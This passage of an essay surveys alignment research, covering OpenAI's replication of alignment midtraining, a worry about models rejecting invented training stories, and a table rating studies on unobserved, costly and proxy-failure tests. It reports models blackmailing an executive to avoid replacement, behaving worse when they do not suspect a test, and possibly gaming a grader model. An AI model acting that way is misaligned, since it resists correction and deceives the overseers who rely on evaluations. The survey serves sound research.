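OpenAI researchers tried to repeat this in a more capable model, with disappointing results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), they trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. They trained another on documents about badly behaved AI. The two models had similar general abilities and differed as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. The model trained on the bad examples even did better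 on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The researchers suspect that reading about misconduct of any kind helps a model learn from later training what to avoid.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a different worry, which it describes as speculative. A very capable model might notice that nobody else ever mentions these stories, conclude that its makers fabricated them, and identify with fictional children who rebel against parents who lied to them. One critic replied that there is no evidence for this and that developers can tell the model the stories are invented and why it is reading them. The essay's author supported telling the model this.

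### How far researchers have tested for regard

These experiments have tested unevenly whether considerate conduct persists unobserved, at a cost, and when a proxy for people's interests fails.

| Work | Unobserved | At a cost | When a proxy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Not a focus | Not a focus | Not a focus |
| *Agentic Misalignment* | Partly, by asking whether the scenario was real | Yes, though without raising the cost in steps | No |
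| *Teaching Claude Why* | Not separately from recognising tests | Yes, in the blackmail and sabotage tests | Partly, through unfamiliar situations |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | No | Only in hypothetical choices | No |
| OpenAI's repetition | Not controlled for | Yes, in some tasks | Partly, through the test of concern for well-being |

The results on unobserved behaviour are the most worrying, because Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 both behaved worse when they seemed not to suspect a test. OpenAI's researchers warn that training on stories about AI could make models better at recognising tests, which would look like improved character.

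The evidence on whether models will give something up for people is more encouraging. A model that declines to blackmail an executive accepts its own replacement and the failure of its assigned goal, at least within the story, and later Claude models consistently decline. But a model that believes the story is a test gives up nothing by declining, and researchers have not gradually raised the stakes to see how much a model would sacrifice for someone's sake.

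The rarest tests are those in which a proxy for people's interests stops matching those interests. The automated audit in Kutasov and colleagues' work did not show whether the better-trained model was following people's interests or only a broader set of signs of them. OpenAI's well-being test addresses people's interests more directly, but another model grades the answers, so a model could do well by writing the kind of answer that graders reward.

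At the dam, engineers could combine the missing tests. They would train the system while injury reports from the campsite were reliable, then disable the phone mast and let the system find out. They would convince it that nobody would ever learn of a release, and raise the price of electricity a little each night. Each morning, they would ask it where the campers were sleeping and what a release would have done to them. If it kept answering correctly but began to open the gates, they would know that ignorance was not the reason.
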